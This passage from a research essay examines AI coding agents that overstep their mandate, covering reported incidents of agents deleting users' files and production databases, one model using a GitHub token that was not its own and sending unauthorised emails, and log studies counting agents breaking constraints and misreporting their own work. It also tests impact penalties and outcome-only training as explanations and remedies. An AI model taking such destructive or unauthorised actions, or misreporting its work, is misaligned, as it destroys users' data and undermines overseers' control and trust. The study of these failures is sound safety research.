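In July, several users of OpenAI's Codex reported that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted their files. OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports", according to a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux that Willison (2026) reproduces. It found that the deletions most often happened when the user had given Codex full access to the machine, with no sandbox and no automatic review of its actions. The model tried to set up a temporary directory by changing `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of a user's personal files, and then deleted `$HOME` by mistake.

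This mistake is easy to make because many harnesses run each command in a fresh shell, so a variable changed in one command returns to its usual value in the next. A command meant to clean up the temporary directory would then delete the user's real directory. Without a backup, the user would be unlikely to recover the files.

Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake". OpenAI has an interest in describing it that way, but its diagnosis rests on several cases with a common pattern, which is more evidence than most incident reports contain. Anthropic's models have also made this kind of error. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the model mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup. Its *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes another loss to a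 collision between variables. Since models from two companies have made such errors, the cause probably isn't specific to one company's training.

Also in July, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database that it had mistaken for a test one. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, describes the case. It happened during a migration, a scripted change to a database's structure, when developers routinely wipe and rebuild test databases. An agent may have little more than an address in a configuration file to identify the database it is connected to, and here the developer had given it unrestricted access to both. Backups restored only part of the data. The mix-up suggests that the agent lacked knowledge, though it could presumably have checked the address before running anything destructive.

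**48,000 files.** In September, a developer asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, or second copy, of a project on a Windows computer. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the developer's reconstruction of what happened:

1. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a script of its own to delete the old copy.
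2. The old copy contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder somewhere else on the disk.
3. The script left the junctions themselves alone but went through them and deleted whatever was on the other side, which was the live project.
4. The script's log counted 55,550 deleted files. The developer attributes 7,332 to the old mirror and the other 48,218 to the live project, which disappeared in 103 seconds.

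The script also damaged the folder where the version-control system Git keeps the project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. The script had finished by the time the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer's original Reddit post is gone. But the proposed cause is easy to test, because anyone with the script could run it on a folder containing junctions and see what it deletes.

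This case fits the vase example poorly. In that example, the robot breaks the vase because the vase is irrelevant to its goal. Here, the mirror was supposed to copy the live project, so even an agent whose only goal was the mirror had good reason to leave the project intact.

### A question answered with a rebuild

Other agents have replaced things that the user only asked about. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's forum, johanstivenrengifo reports asking the platform's built-in agent to analyze a connection error. The agent deleted the Postgres database and its disk, which held about 400 MB of backups of a production database, then installed a new database with an empty disk. The user marked the thread as solved, but nobody in it reports recovering the data.

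A fresh database may well have fixed the connection error, so this case looks more like the vase example. The word "analyze" was also a fairly clear sign that the agent should report back before changing anything. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's agent holds destructive operations for the user to review. Either that safeguard failed, it did not yet exist, or the user approved a change without realizing what it would destroy. The forum post alone isn't enough to tell which.

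*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the transcript of a smaller example, in which a user asked why one slide in a presentation was in landscape format. The agent assumed the user didn't want landscape and changed the whole document to 4:3, which it wrongly called portrait. The user wanted every slide in 16:9 landscape. The change was easy to undo. The mistake resembles the ones Lim and Neo provoked by continuing real sessions with questions, and it suggests that the agent misjudged what it was allowed to do or tried too hard to help. Ignorance of consequences explains little here, because the agent knew it was editing the document.

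### What an agent's apology is worth

Several of these stories became famous because the agent wrote a confession. When Crane asked the agent at PocketOS why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking, acted without being asked, and "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this as the agent "on the record". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advises readers to treat details from the chatbot with some suspicion.

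When a coding agent explains why it ran a damaging command, the explanation may not give the real cause. A model writes an explanation the same way it writes everything else, by continuing the text in front of it. That text includes the command, the damage, the rules and a question from an unhappy user, but no record of the computation that produced the command. The model is likely to apologize for breaking the rules whatever the real cause was.

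A log would show whether the PocketOS agent opened Railway's documentation before it acted. But a log could confirm the agent's claim, in its confession, about what it had been assuming only if the model had written out its reasoning at the time. The agent also misapplied one of its rules in the confession. The rule it quoted forbids destructive *git* commands without an explicit request, but the agent deleted the volume through a web request to Railway. It surely ignored the spirit of the rule, but the quoted text doesn't support Crane's conclusion that it broke every safety rule it had.

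The confession also fits too many explanations. Guessing about the volume suggests missing knowledge, acting without being asked suggests misjudged permission, and trying to "fix" the mismatch suggests excessive helpfulness. Agents can be wrong about even simple facts, as Replit's agent was about whether a rollback was possible. Restarting the session many times from just before the deletion, with one fact changed, would give better evidence. If the agent still deleted the volume when a label marked it as production, missing knowledge would be a poor explanation.

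### What 20,574 sessions contained

Tang and colleagues collected logs of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Most of the logs covered September 2024 to April 2026 and came from SpecStory, a tool that saves a user's chats with a coding agent as files in the project. The rest came from users who agreed to publish their sessions through another logging tool between January and April 2026.

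The researchers had GPT-5.4 read each session and pick out episodes of "misalignment", defined as a visible breakdown that the user corrected or complained about. It found 29,896 candidates, then removed those that the quoted evidence did not support in a second pass, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and accepted 93% of them. GPT-5.4 then labeled every episode by what went wrong, why, how much damage it did and whether anyone fixed it.

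| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| It misread what the user wanted | 26.95% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| It misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% |
| It went beyond the request on its own initiative | 10.20% |
| It ran a malformed command or used a tool wrongly | 2.87% |

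An episode can have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

The sixth row covers what Tang and colleagues call "self-initiated overreach", with about 1,640 episodes, or eight per 100 sessions. Typically the agent treated a question as permission to change the code, or a narrow task as permission to add infrastructure that nobody wanted.

That row omits some overreach, in the sense of acting outside the mandate. An agent that runs a forbidden command is counted in the first row, as Replit's would have been. But the first row also includes agents that kept asking for confirmation after the user told them to stop, ignored an existing to-do list or refused to take a screenshot. These agents disobeyed but may not have changed anything they shouldn't have. The share of episodes involving overreach could therefore be well above 10%, but it is not the sum of the two rows.

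Lasting damage was rare. In 90.50% of episodes, the user lost only time, effort or trust, and in another 8.44% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. The damage was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes, or about one for every 1,900 sessions. In most of these 11, the agent crossed a clear limit on its authority, for example by finalizing a release without confirmation or by rewriting Git history and deleting uncommitted work. In one, the agent installed older versions of core packages in an environment for training models. In five of the 11, the damage was outside the project, such as in a cloud service.

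Serious damage is clearly uncommon in these logs, but the figure of 11 is uncertain. Tang and colleagues compared the model's labels with those of experts on 100 episodes, and its severity labels matched only 64% of the time. They also repeated the analysis of 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8 and found that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes. Across the whole dataset, 2% would be more than 300 episodes.

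The agents were not necessarily safe when left alone, even though damage was rare. Most logs don't show how an episode ended. In those that do, the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 2.99% of cases, and after the user objected in 91.49%. Damage also spread further in command-line sessions, where users tend to delegate larger tasks. It affected something outside the project in 7.82% of the episodes with damage there, compared with 1.60% in sessions inside a code editor. The agents and tasks also differed between the two groups, so the interface itself may not be responsible.

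Things seem to have improved between February 2025 and April 2026. The number of episodes per user message fell, and so did the share of episodes that involved self-initiated overreach. Broken constraints made up a growing share, but because episodes became less frequent overall, this doesn't show that agents broke constraints more often. The data ends before GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out.

### What the study can reveal about causes

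The labels for causes look at first like the evidence needed to choose between the candidate explanations of overreach.

| Tang and colleagues' label | What it means | Share of episodes | Candidate cause it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following failure | The agent broke a clear instruction, and nothing more specific explains why | 36.49% | None in particular |
| Cannot determine | The log does not reveal the cause | 26.85% | None |
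| Underspecified instruction | The request left a gap, and the agent filled it wrongly | 15.36% | Misspecified objective or misjudged permission |
| Premature action | The agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.11% | Missing knowledge |
| Scope overreach | The agent knew what the user wanted but did more | 9.47% | None in particular |
| Context loss | The agent's action did not fit something settled earlier in the session | 4.30% | Missing knowledge, loosely |
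| Default-driven override | The agent followed its usual habits over a stated preference | 2.44% | Some effect of training |

Some episodes have two causes, so these shares also add up to more than 100%. The last column is an interpretation, since Tang and colleagues did not test these candidates.

Most of the labels don't explain much. "Scope overreach" accounts for 66.99% of the episodes of self-initiated overreach, but it only restates that the agent did too much. "Instruction-following failure" accounts for 73.68% of the episodes of broken constraints, and it only restates that the agent didn't follow instructions. Together with the undeterminable cases, these labels cover roughly seven in ten episodes.

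The informative labels are also uncertain. The model matched the experts' final decision about the cause 72% of the time, and the two experts had initially agreed on only 65% of cases. Tang and colleagues conclude that the judgment itself is difficult, which is plausible because a chat log rarely shows whether an agent misunderstood its permissions or ignored them.

One of the paper's own examples is hard to categorize. A user wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent edited the configuration of Amazon's user-account service, which replaced the whole pool of accounts. The user complained that this had destroyed existing users' data, then found that the agent's next changes would delete the pool again. The paper labels the case a "constraint violation", which its codebook reserves for instructions the user has stated literally, but it also describes the constraint as one the agent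 should have inferred. The first replacement, at least, could equally be an example of missing knowledge.

The study's largest gap as a measure of overreach is that it counts only actions to which someone objected. Of the candidates that the second pass discarded, 14.97% (about 2,060) were unrequested actions that drew no complaint, more than the roughly 1,640 cases that remained as self-initiated overreach. The 2,060 figure is probably an undercount, because the researchers instructed the model in their prompt to leave out failures in work that the agent had started on its own. Some of the users will have been pleased with the extra work, and others may never have noticed it.

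Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and finished tasks while neglecting stated constraints and honest reporting, which are harder to measure. This explanation is close to the theory behind impact penalties. They offer it as only one possible reason for the changing mix of episodes, and the logs contain no information about how the models were trained.

### VeriHarm-Bench

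A benchmark can count damage that users would miss. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured "harmful success", where an agent completes a harmless request but does unintended damage on the way.

Chen and colleagues began with ordinary coding tasks that already had a test for correctness. A language model made a small change to each request, leaving more unsaid or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a second test to detect a particular kind of harm. Another agent then attempted the revised task without seeing either test. If it failed the task or completed it without causing the harm, the first model could revise the request and try again, up to five attempts in all. This produced 1,046 tasks on which an agent had both succeeded and caused harm. Chen and colleagues kept the 150 that other models rated highest for quality.

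In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to the end of another and renumbers the lines. The revised request adds that running the script again should not add the same content twice. One agent met this requirement by emptying the source file after copying it. The task test passed because the merged file was correct, but the user had never asked for any change to the source file.

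Chen and colleagues then tested four newer models on the 150 tasks. On average, the models completed 95.1% of the tasks, 37.0% without causing the harm and 58.2% while causing it. The rate of these harmful successes ranged from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Chen and colleagues selected every task because it had already caused harm, so these figures don't estimate how often agents do damage in normal use. Still, the tested models were stronger than any used to build the benchmark, so greater ability did not eliminate the problem. Anyone who trains or evaluates agents only on task success would miss most of this damage.

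### Why headlines and logs disagree

News reports and session logs cover different sets of events. Incidents tend to make the news when the damage is severe, the product is well known and the story is good, and a confession makes coverage more likely. Nobody reports how many similar sessions ended uneventfully, so news reports can't be used to calculate a rate. They can also attribute the damage to the wrong program. In March 2026, a user reported that Claude Code was erasing uncommitted work every ten minutes, and *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) repeated the claim as fact. The user later traced the problem to a homemade tool that was still running in the background and kept resetting the folder.

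A study of logs covers a known number of sessions, but it can easily miss a rare disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent destroys a production database once in every 100,000 sessions. A study of 20,574 sessions would have about an 80% chance of containing no such case. If users ran a million sessions a day, about ten databases would be destroyed daily, enough to supply news stories.

The logs also come from people who chose to publish them, many of them early adopters, and they leave out private company projects, where mistakes may do the most harm. Some severe failures may be missing too, because SpecStory stores its logs inside the project folder. A deletion like the one in September could erase the session's log before the user published it.

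AI companies are better able to measure overreach because they can examine sessions in which nobody complained and compare one model with the next. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-5.6 exceeds the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did. But that report gives only the direction of the change, and Sottiaux's "handful" of deletions is only a rough count, so neither can be compared with a rate such as eight episodes per 100 sessions. A company that counts only severe actions will also get a much lower rate than researchers who count every complaint.

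The difference in sampling affects the apparent causes as well as the rates. In the PocketOS, Codex, production-database and 48,000-file cases, the agent was apparently wrong about what its command would destroy. In Tang and colleagues' logs, acting without enough knowledge of the project accounts for only about one episode in nine, and broken instructions are far more common. Both patterns could be accurate. An agent that correctly foresees the loss of a company's database will usually hold back, so disasters will tend to involve mistaken beliefs. Ignoring a rule about how to edit a file usually causes only irritation, so such incidents tend to appear in logs but not in public reports.

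## Would an impact penalty single out the actions people object to?

An impact penalty that identified overreach would penalize an agent more for destroying a user's credentials than for clearing out junk. The five-file clean-up from the benchmark by Qu and colleagues is small enough to check this by hand. The illustration below uses an idealized directory and invented rewards.

### Five files and 32 states

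The directory holds the trash (`scratch.tmp` and `.DS_Store`), the only copy of the credentials (`.env.old`), and two project files (`README.md` and `notes.txt`). Each of these five files is either present or gone, so the directory has $2^5 = 32$ possible states. Suppose the agent can delete files but cannot restore them. With $k$ files left, it can still reach $2^k$ states, including the current one.

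Relative reachability penalizes an action by the share of states it makes unreachable. The version used here has no discount and compares the action with an inaction baseline, in which the agent does nothing and all 32 states stay reachable. The requested clean-up leaves three files and 8 reachable states, so its penalty is 24/32, or 0.75.

| What the agent deletes | States still reachable | Penalty |
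|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 0 |
| `scratch.tmp` only | 16 | 16/32 = 0.5 |
| `.env.old` only | 16 | 16/32 = 0.5 |
| Both trash files, as requested | 8 | 24/32 = 0.75 |
| Both trash files and `.env.old` | 4 | 28/32 = 0.875 |
| Everything | 1 | 31/32 ≈ 0.97 |

By this measure, the clean-up the user asked for is worse than destroying the credentials. Any threshold low enough to flag the loss of `.env.old` also flags the clean-up. The formula gives every file the same weight, so only the number of files the agent deletes matters.

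Krakovna and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They note that people value some states much more than others, and suggest weighting each state separately, with weights that a system could learn from human feedback. Suppose the eight states with no trash get equal weight and the other 24 get none. The clean-up then gets no penalty, because all eight remain reachable, while deleting `.env.old` gets a penalty of 0.5. That ranking is right, but only because the weights already include the hard part of the task, which was working out that those two files are trash and the others may matter.

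### When the wrong ranking does no harm

An agent trained with a penalty doesn't have to rank actions correctly as long as it prefers the right one once the task reward is included. Relative reachability does better by this standard than it appears to in the table.

Suppose the clean-up earns a reward of 1, and deleting `.env.old` as well earns a little more, $g$, perhaps because whoever wrote the reward liked empty directories. The agent pays the penalty once, on the state it leaves behind, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. Two conditions have to hold:

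$$1 > 0.75\,\lambda \qquad\qquad g < 0.125\,\lambda$$

The clean-up is worth doing if $\lambda$ is below 4/3 (the left-hand condition). The agent then does better to keep `.env.old` if $\lambda$ is above $8g$ (the right-hand condition), because deleting it after the clean-up adds 0.875 − 0.75 = 0.125 to the penalty. Some $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions as long as $g$ is less than 1/6. For example, with $g$ at 0.1 and $\lambda$ at 1, the agent nets 0.25 for the clean-up alone and 0.225 if it also deletes the credentials, so it keeps them.

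The penalty can therefore still work despite the wrong ranking. An agent that gains nothing from deleting `.env.old` will leave it alone at any positive weight, and will still do the job at any weight below 4/3. But if the reward counts deleted files, at half a point each, then $g$ is 0.5 and no weight both protects the file and lets the agent do the job. Whether the penalty helps depends on how the reward is wrong, which the designer doesn't know.

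The margin also shrinks as the job grows. If the user wants $n$ trash files deleted, a suitable weight exists only when

$$g < \frac{1}{2^{\,n+1} - 2}$$

For two files this is 1/6, and for ten it is 1/2046. Each requested deletion halves the number of states that remain, which also halves the penalty for the next deletion. An agent that has emptied a large cache would incur almost no further penalty for taking the credentials too.

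A suitable weight can also be hard to find. Armstrong and Levinstein feared that an agent could jump straight from idle to dangerous, and this can happen even with five files. If $g$ is 0.16, only a weight between 1.28 and 1.33 works. A designer who starts at 4 and keeps halving the weight will go from 2, where the agent does nothing, to 1, where it deletes the credentials.

Backups remove the problem and the penalty together. If the agent can restore any file, every state stays reachable whatever it deletes, and all the penalties in the table become zero, including the one for wiping the directory. That is sensible as a measure of permanent loss. But a user who comes back to an empty directory would still object, and the measure would have given no warning. (With a discount, the extra steps needed to restore the files would count for a little.)

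### The same files under AUP

Attainable utility preservation penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. For example, the goals could be deploying the project, which needs `.env.old`, and reading the documentation, which needs `README.md`. Each goal has a value of 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if not. If the agent does nothing, the values add up to 2, and Turner and colleagues calculate the penalty by dividing the change by that total.

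| What the agent deletes | Penalty with both goals | Penalty with the documentation goal only |
|---|---|---|
| Both trash files | 0 | 0 |
| `.env.old` | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0 |
| `README.md` | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/1 = 1 |
| `notes.txt` | 0 | 0 |

When AUP uses both goals, it produces the ranking people want, with no penalty for the clean-up and a large one for destroying the credentials. Without the deployment goal, destroying the credentials carries no penalty either. Deleting `notes.txt` carries no penalty in either column because nobody thought of a goal that needs it.

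AUP was originally appealing because its goals could be random, and in one gridworld five random goals were enough. They would not be enough here, because if a random goal assigns an arbitrary value to each of the 32 states, then on average no file matters more than any other, and the expected penalty for deleting `scratch.tmp` is the same as for deleting `.env.old`. Random goals worked with the crate because wedging it in a corner removes more options than pushing it aside, but there is no comparable difference between deleting one file and deleting another.

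Goals drawn from real software work should do better, since many jobs need credentials and hardly any need `scratch.tmp`. But AUP relies on damage affecting many goals at once. It offers no guarantee against an action that ruins only one goal, and losing one project's credentials may well be such an action.

### Size and harm

The five-file example is a small case of an objection that Lindner and colleagues illustrate with a chemical plant. An AI system runs the plant and earns reward for its rate of production, minus an impact penalty proportional to the mass of waste released. One reaction releases a lot of harmless oxygen, and another releases a small amount of something toxic. The toxic reaction incurs the smaller penalty, so the system prefers it. No weight on the penalty fixes this, because with a high weight the system shuts down the plant, and with a lower one it still prefers the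 toxic reaction.

They add that a penalty on all change also discourages improvements. If the system found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, people would want it to go ahead. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, but an average is little help in judging a change to a particular file. They also accepted that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. Some of the unrequested actions that drew no complaint in Tang and colleagues' logs were probably of this kind.

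An impact penalty would also penalize ordinary commands. Lindner and colleagues note that where every normal action has wide effects, the penalty stops the agent from acting unless its weight is too low to protect anything. Computers are somewhat like such an environment. Installing one package can write thousands of files to a cache, and a test run updates many logs and timestamps. A designer could measure only the features that matter, but could easily choose the wrong ones. Many projects have Git ignore both their caches and their `.env` files, so a measure that skipped whatever Git ignores would also skip the credentials in those `.env` files.

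Not all the researchers who built these measures expected them to match human judgment. *SafeLife 1.0* states that a full account of an agent's effects would need theories of causality and moral responsibility, and instead uses a rule of thumb suited to its own game. A penalty could also stop an AI from seizing power, as Turner hoped, and still be far too coarse to protect a 2-kilobyte file.

### The same change, with and without permission

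Better weights and goals could fix the ranking of the five files, but they would not help when the change is identical and only the permission differs.

Suppose two users have identical directories. One writes "tidy this up", and the other writes "delete everything in here, including `.env.old`". In both sessions the agent runs the same command and deletes the same files. Only the first is overreach, but a function of the state before, the state after and a baseline must give both sessions the same score, so no threshold on that score can separate them.

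| | The user authorised it | The user did not authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| **Large change** | Deleting a database at the user's request | Deleting a database to fix a login error |
| **Little or no change** | Reading the file the user asked about | Using a colleague's credentials |

A penalty on change separates the rows of this table, but overreach is in the right-hand column, so the penalty matches overreach only in the top right and bottom left cells.

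Agents do take actions that belong in the bottom right cell. The American Bazaar reports that Claude Opus 4.6 used a GitHub access token that was not its own. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic also found that the model had, in rare instances, sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks. An email only adds one message to an inbox, but few people would want an agent to email their clients without being asked.

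*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a purer case, in which an agent proposed to run a project script that was supposed to check dependencies. When the researchers ran it in a sandbox, the script read the protected `.env` file and tried to connect to outside servers. The sandbox stopped the connections, and a comparison of the files before and after found no lasting change. Their automated approver still blocked the command, because a dependency check has no reason to read credentials. Wu, Chen and colleagues also note that deleting the same set of files can be the purpose of one task and a disaster in another.

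AUP also penalizes gains in the agent's ability, but this doesn't do much to catch a borrowed token if the token is sitting in a readable file. AUP's baseline assumes that the agent does nothing for one step and then acts as effectively as possible, which already includes picking up the token. Taking it now therefore changes the score only by the one step it saves. Inaction rollouts, which dealt with the off-switch, don't help here because the token is still there after several steps of doing nothing.

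Permission can also change while everything else stays fixed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical trading agent that may place orders of up to $10,000. While one order waits in a queue, someone withdraws its pre-clearance. The system should now refuse that order, even though neither the order nor the agent's general authority has changed.

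Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a forced overwrite of shared Git history, but had wrongly treated something the user said, such as "clean up the PR", as consent. Anthropic also tested a version that was given only the agent's actions, without the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. The sample is small and the classifier is a language model with no explicit impact formula, but these are the errors we would expect from the two-user example, because judging an action alone can reveal danger but not whether the user wants the action.

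People also object to harm that breaches no permission, and a penalty has a better chance of singling out these actions. The "harmful successes" in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues involve damage, regardless of what the user authorised. They include deleting unrelated files, corrupting data and weakening access controls. The first two appear to make some states unreachable or some goals unachievable. Weakened access controls are harder to penalise because an agent can reverse a change to a folder's permissions with one command. Undiscounted relative reachability therefore scores the change at zero unless the model of the world includes the people who might read the folder in the meantime.

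### Putting permission into the state

A defender of impact penalties can reply that the two users' sessions were in different states, because only one conversation contained permission to delete `.env.old`. If the state includes the conversation, a function of the state can take different values for the two sessions.

This is correct, and some designs for controlling agents do something like it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) defines a state that combines facts about the agent, such as its model, memory and tools, with the context of its authorisation, including the phase of the task. A designer could also add a permanent record of whether the agent has ever exceeded its mandate. Relative reachability would then penalise the first breach, because the agent could no longer reach any state with a clean record.

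Something still has to decide when to mark the record, which requires knowing the authorised set ($A$ in Qu and colleagues' definition). A system that knows $A$ can refuse the action directly, without measuring any distance. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* takes the user's grant as given and explicitly leaves inferring unstated intent outside its scope. Disputes over coding agents are usually about that unstated intent.

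*Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes a system for agents that use websites. The system first predicts what an action would commit the user to, such as a subscription or a purchase, and then separately checks whether the task authorised each commitment. Every authorisation must cite the user's own words. The predictions include the consequences of leaving things alone, such as submitting a form on which a box is already ticked. An impact penalty that compares the box before and after would not count this, because the agent didn't change the box.

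### Using the user's own goals

AUP failed to protect the credentials when nobody had listed deployment as an auxiliary goal. It also measured the agent's abilities, although the user's were at stake. Both faults suggest that the auxiliary goals should be those of the people affected.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, worked this out for simple agents in gridworlds. Their agent has a set of value functions, each describing how good a state would be for someone who might act there later, with a probability for each. In one version the agent receives an extra reward when it finishes, which in simplified notation is

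$$\alpha \sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s_{\text{end}}),\ V(s_0)\big)$$

$V$ is a possible value function, $P(V)$ is its probability, $s_0$ is the starting state and $s_{\text{end}}$ is the state the agent leaves behind. The "caring coefficient" $\alpha$ sets how much other people count. Because of the minimum, the agent loses reward for leaving someone worse off and gains none for leaving them better off.

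In the five-file directory, suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the user will need to deploy from these credentials, and that deploying is worth 1. The penalty is then $0.1\alpha$ for deleting `.env.old` and zero for deleting the trash. This ranks the two deletions correctly, even though the agent is fairly sure nobody needs `.env.old`.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also offer a worst-case version, which scores the end state using whichever possible value function gives it the lowest value. This protects the credentials fully if the agent has even the slightest suspicion that they matter. But if the agent can imagine even one user who wants `scratch.tmp`, the clean-up brings the worst case down to zero, and deleting `.env.old` afterwards can't lower it further. Naiff and Goel suggest a similarly cautious rule, in which an act counts as impactful if it is impactful to any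 human. They think this makes it easier to combine several people's views about impact than to combine their values in general, a problem that *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) also addresses. In a shared code repository, such a rule might protect nearly everything.

This reply improves the penalty more than the other two do, but the penalty still doesn't test for permission. An agent that uses a colleague's token may serve the user's goals very well and leave the colleague able to do everything they could before. The colleague would object anyway, because nobody asked them. The penalty would count that objection only if the value functions included a wish to be asked, and the designer would then be writing the rules of permission by hand again.

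### Measuring from the narrowest sufficient action

Inaction is an odd baseline for a clean-up task, because doing the task at all counts as a deviation. Amodei and colleagues suggested using an action known to be safe as the baseline instead. For a coding agent, the obvious candidate is the smallest action that does what the user asked.

With the requested clean-up as the baseline, eight states are reachable and the clean-up carries no penalty. Deleting `.env.old` carries a penalty of 4/32 = 0.125, whether or not the trash is deleted too, and deleting everything carries one of 7/32, or about 0.22. These penalties rank the actions in the right order, and the designer no longer has to find a penalty weight low enough to allow the task.

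This baseline works better for side effects than for overreach. In Lim and Neo's test with a read-only file, every action sufficient to complete the task included unlocking the file, so a penalty measured from the narrowest of those actions would not count breaking the rule.

It also assumes that somebody can identify the narrowest sufficient action. For code changes, *TRIM* (2026) defines this as the shortest patch that can be made by removing lines from the agent's patch and still correctly completes the task. Which patch qualifies depends on how one checks correctness.

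### Whether the smallest patch is the right one

A patch can be too small. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, describes patches that repair one code path but leave an equivalent one broken, such as updating the JSON output but not the XML. Other patches alter a program's output when the fault lies in its input. The paper classifies scope creep, where a patch mixes in unrelated edits, as a separate kind of failure. An agent pushed to change less could avoid scope creep but make more partial fixes instead.

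Unrelated edits are also a poor sign that the fix itself is wrong. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) sorted 305 security patches into those that fixed the root cause and those that only suppressed a symptom. The repair tool Kumushi made unrelated edits in 38 of its 129 root-cause fixes (29%) and 5 of its 23 symptom fixes (22%). It made such edits more often than Codex did, but it also fixed the root cause in 85% of its patches, compared with 78% for Codex. The difference in root-cause fixes was not statistically significant.

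Good fixes don't have to be large. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) gave repair agents a diagnosis of how each fault might have arisen. With the diagnoses, one of the agents, RepairAgent, produced a working patch two to three times as often, depending on the model. The diagnoses did not make the changes to existing code any larger. Patch size and quality seem fairly independent.

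Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*. They took 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, undid each block of changes separately and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as needed if the tests then failed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and another 13% were documentation. In the code itself, an average of 88.7% of an agent's blocks were needed, compared with 86.4% of a developer's. On a stricter check, which partly uses the developer's patch as its standard, developers were 4.5 percentage points ahead.

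Goel and colleagues also tested whether they could identify out-of-place blocks, meaning those outside every function that the developer had touched, by their size. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, size scored 0.478, while their test of whether the block was needed scored 0.718. A penalty on the number of changed lines would therefore have been no better than chance at picking out the code that a developer would probably have left alone.

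The unneeded code is still a concern because, on SWE-bench Verified, 89% of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues probed changed how the program behaved. *TRIM* attributes such excess to edits left over from the agent's search for a solution, but Goel and colleagues traced only 154 of 3,987 unneeded blocks to exploring and debugging. Agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 as part of the fix, where they are harder to separate from what the task required. Most of the unneeded edits are in files the user wanted changed, so few would count as overreach.

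Finally, Goel and colleagues tried to approximate the narrowest sufficient patch using only what an agent has available. They removed every block they could without causing the agent's own tests or the project's existing tests to fail. This removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the removed blocks were needed, and 11% of the pruned patches no longer solved the task. Most of the wrongly removed blocks did things that none of those tests covered. A penalty measured from the pruned patch would have penalized agents for writing these needed blocks.

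## Does training that rewards only the result cause overreach?

The theory behind impact penalties could be right about what causes overreach even if the penalties measure it poorly. Outcome-only training, which ignores how a coding agent reached its result, is the closest equivalent of the vase robot's incomplete reward. If the theory is right, this training should leave agents careless about whatever the score omits, and penalizing the damage should make them more careful.

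### How outcome-only training works

Outcome-only training needs a large supply of tasks that a computer can mark. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen developers build these tasks from GitHub. Their software takes a change that a project has accepted and separates the fix from its tests. It restores the code to its state before the fix and puts it in a container, an isolated environment, with a script that runs the tests. The script must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. During training, the agent tries to fix the bug and earns a reward of 1 if the script passes and 0 if it fails.

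This reward depends only on the final state of the parts of the project that the tests use. An agent that fixes the bug but also deletes a folder the tests never use still gets a reward of 1.

Many developers then have the model attempt each task several times and compare the attempts. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average for the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

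Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

### Four attempts with equal scores

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a bug fix and all four pass the tests. In the fourth, it also deletes an unrelated folder. The table shows the advantages with and without an invented penalty of 0.4 for the deletion.

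| | Attempts 1 to 3 | Attempt 4, with the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the tests | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage | 0 | 0 |
| Reward with the penalty | 1 | 0.6 |
| Advantage with the penalty | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Without the penalty, no attempt is better than average, so the model learns nothing from this task. The same is true if all four attempts fail. With the penalty, the advantages are +0.1 and −0.3 in either case, and the deletion becomes less likely.

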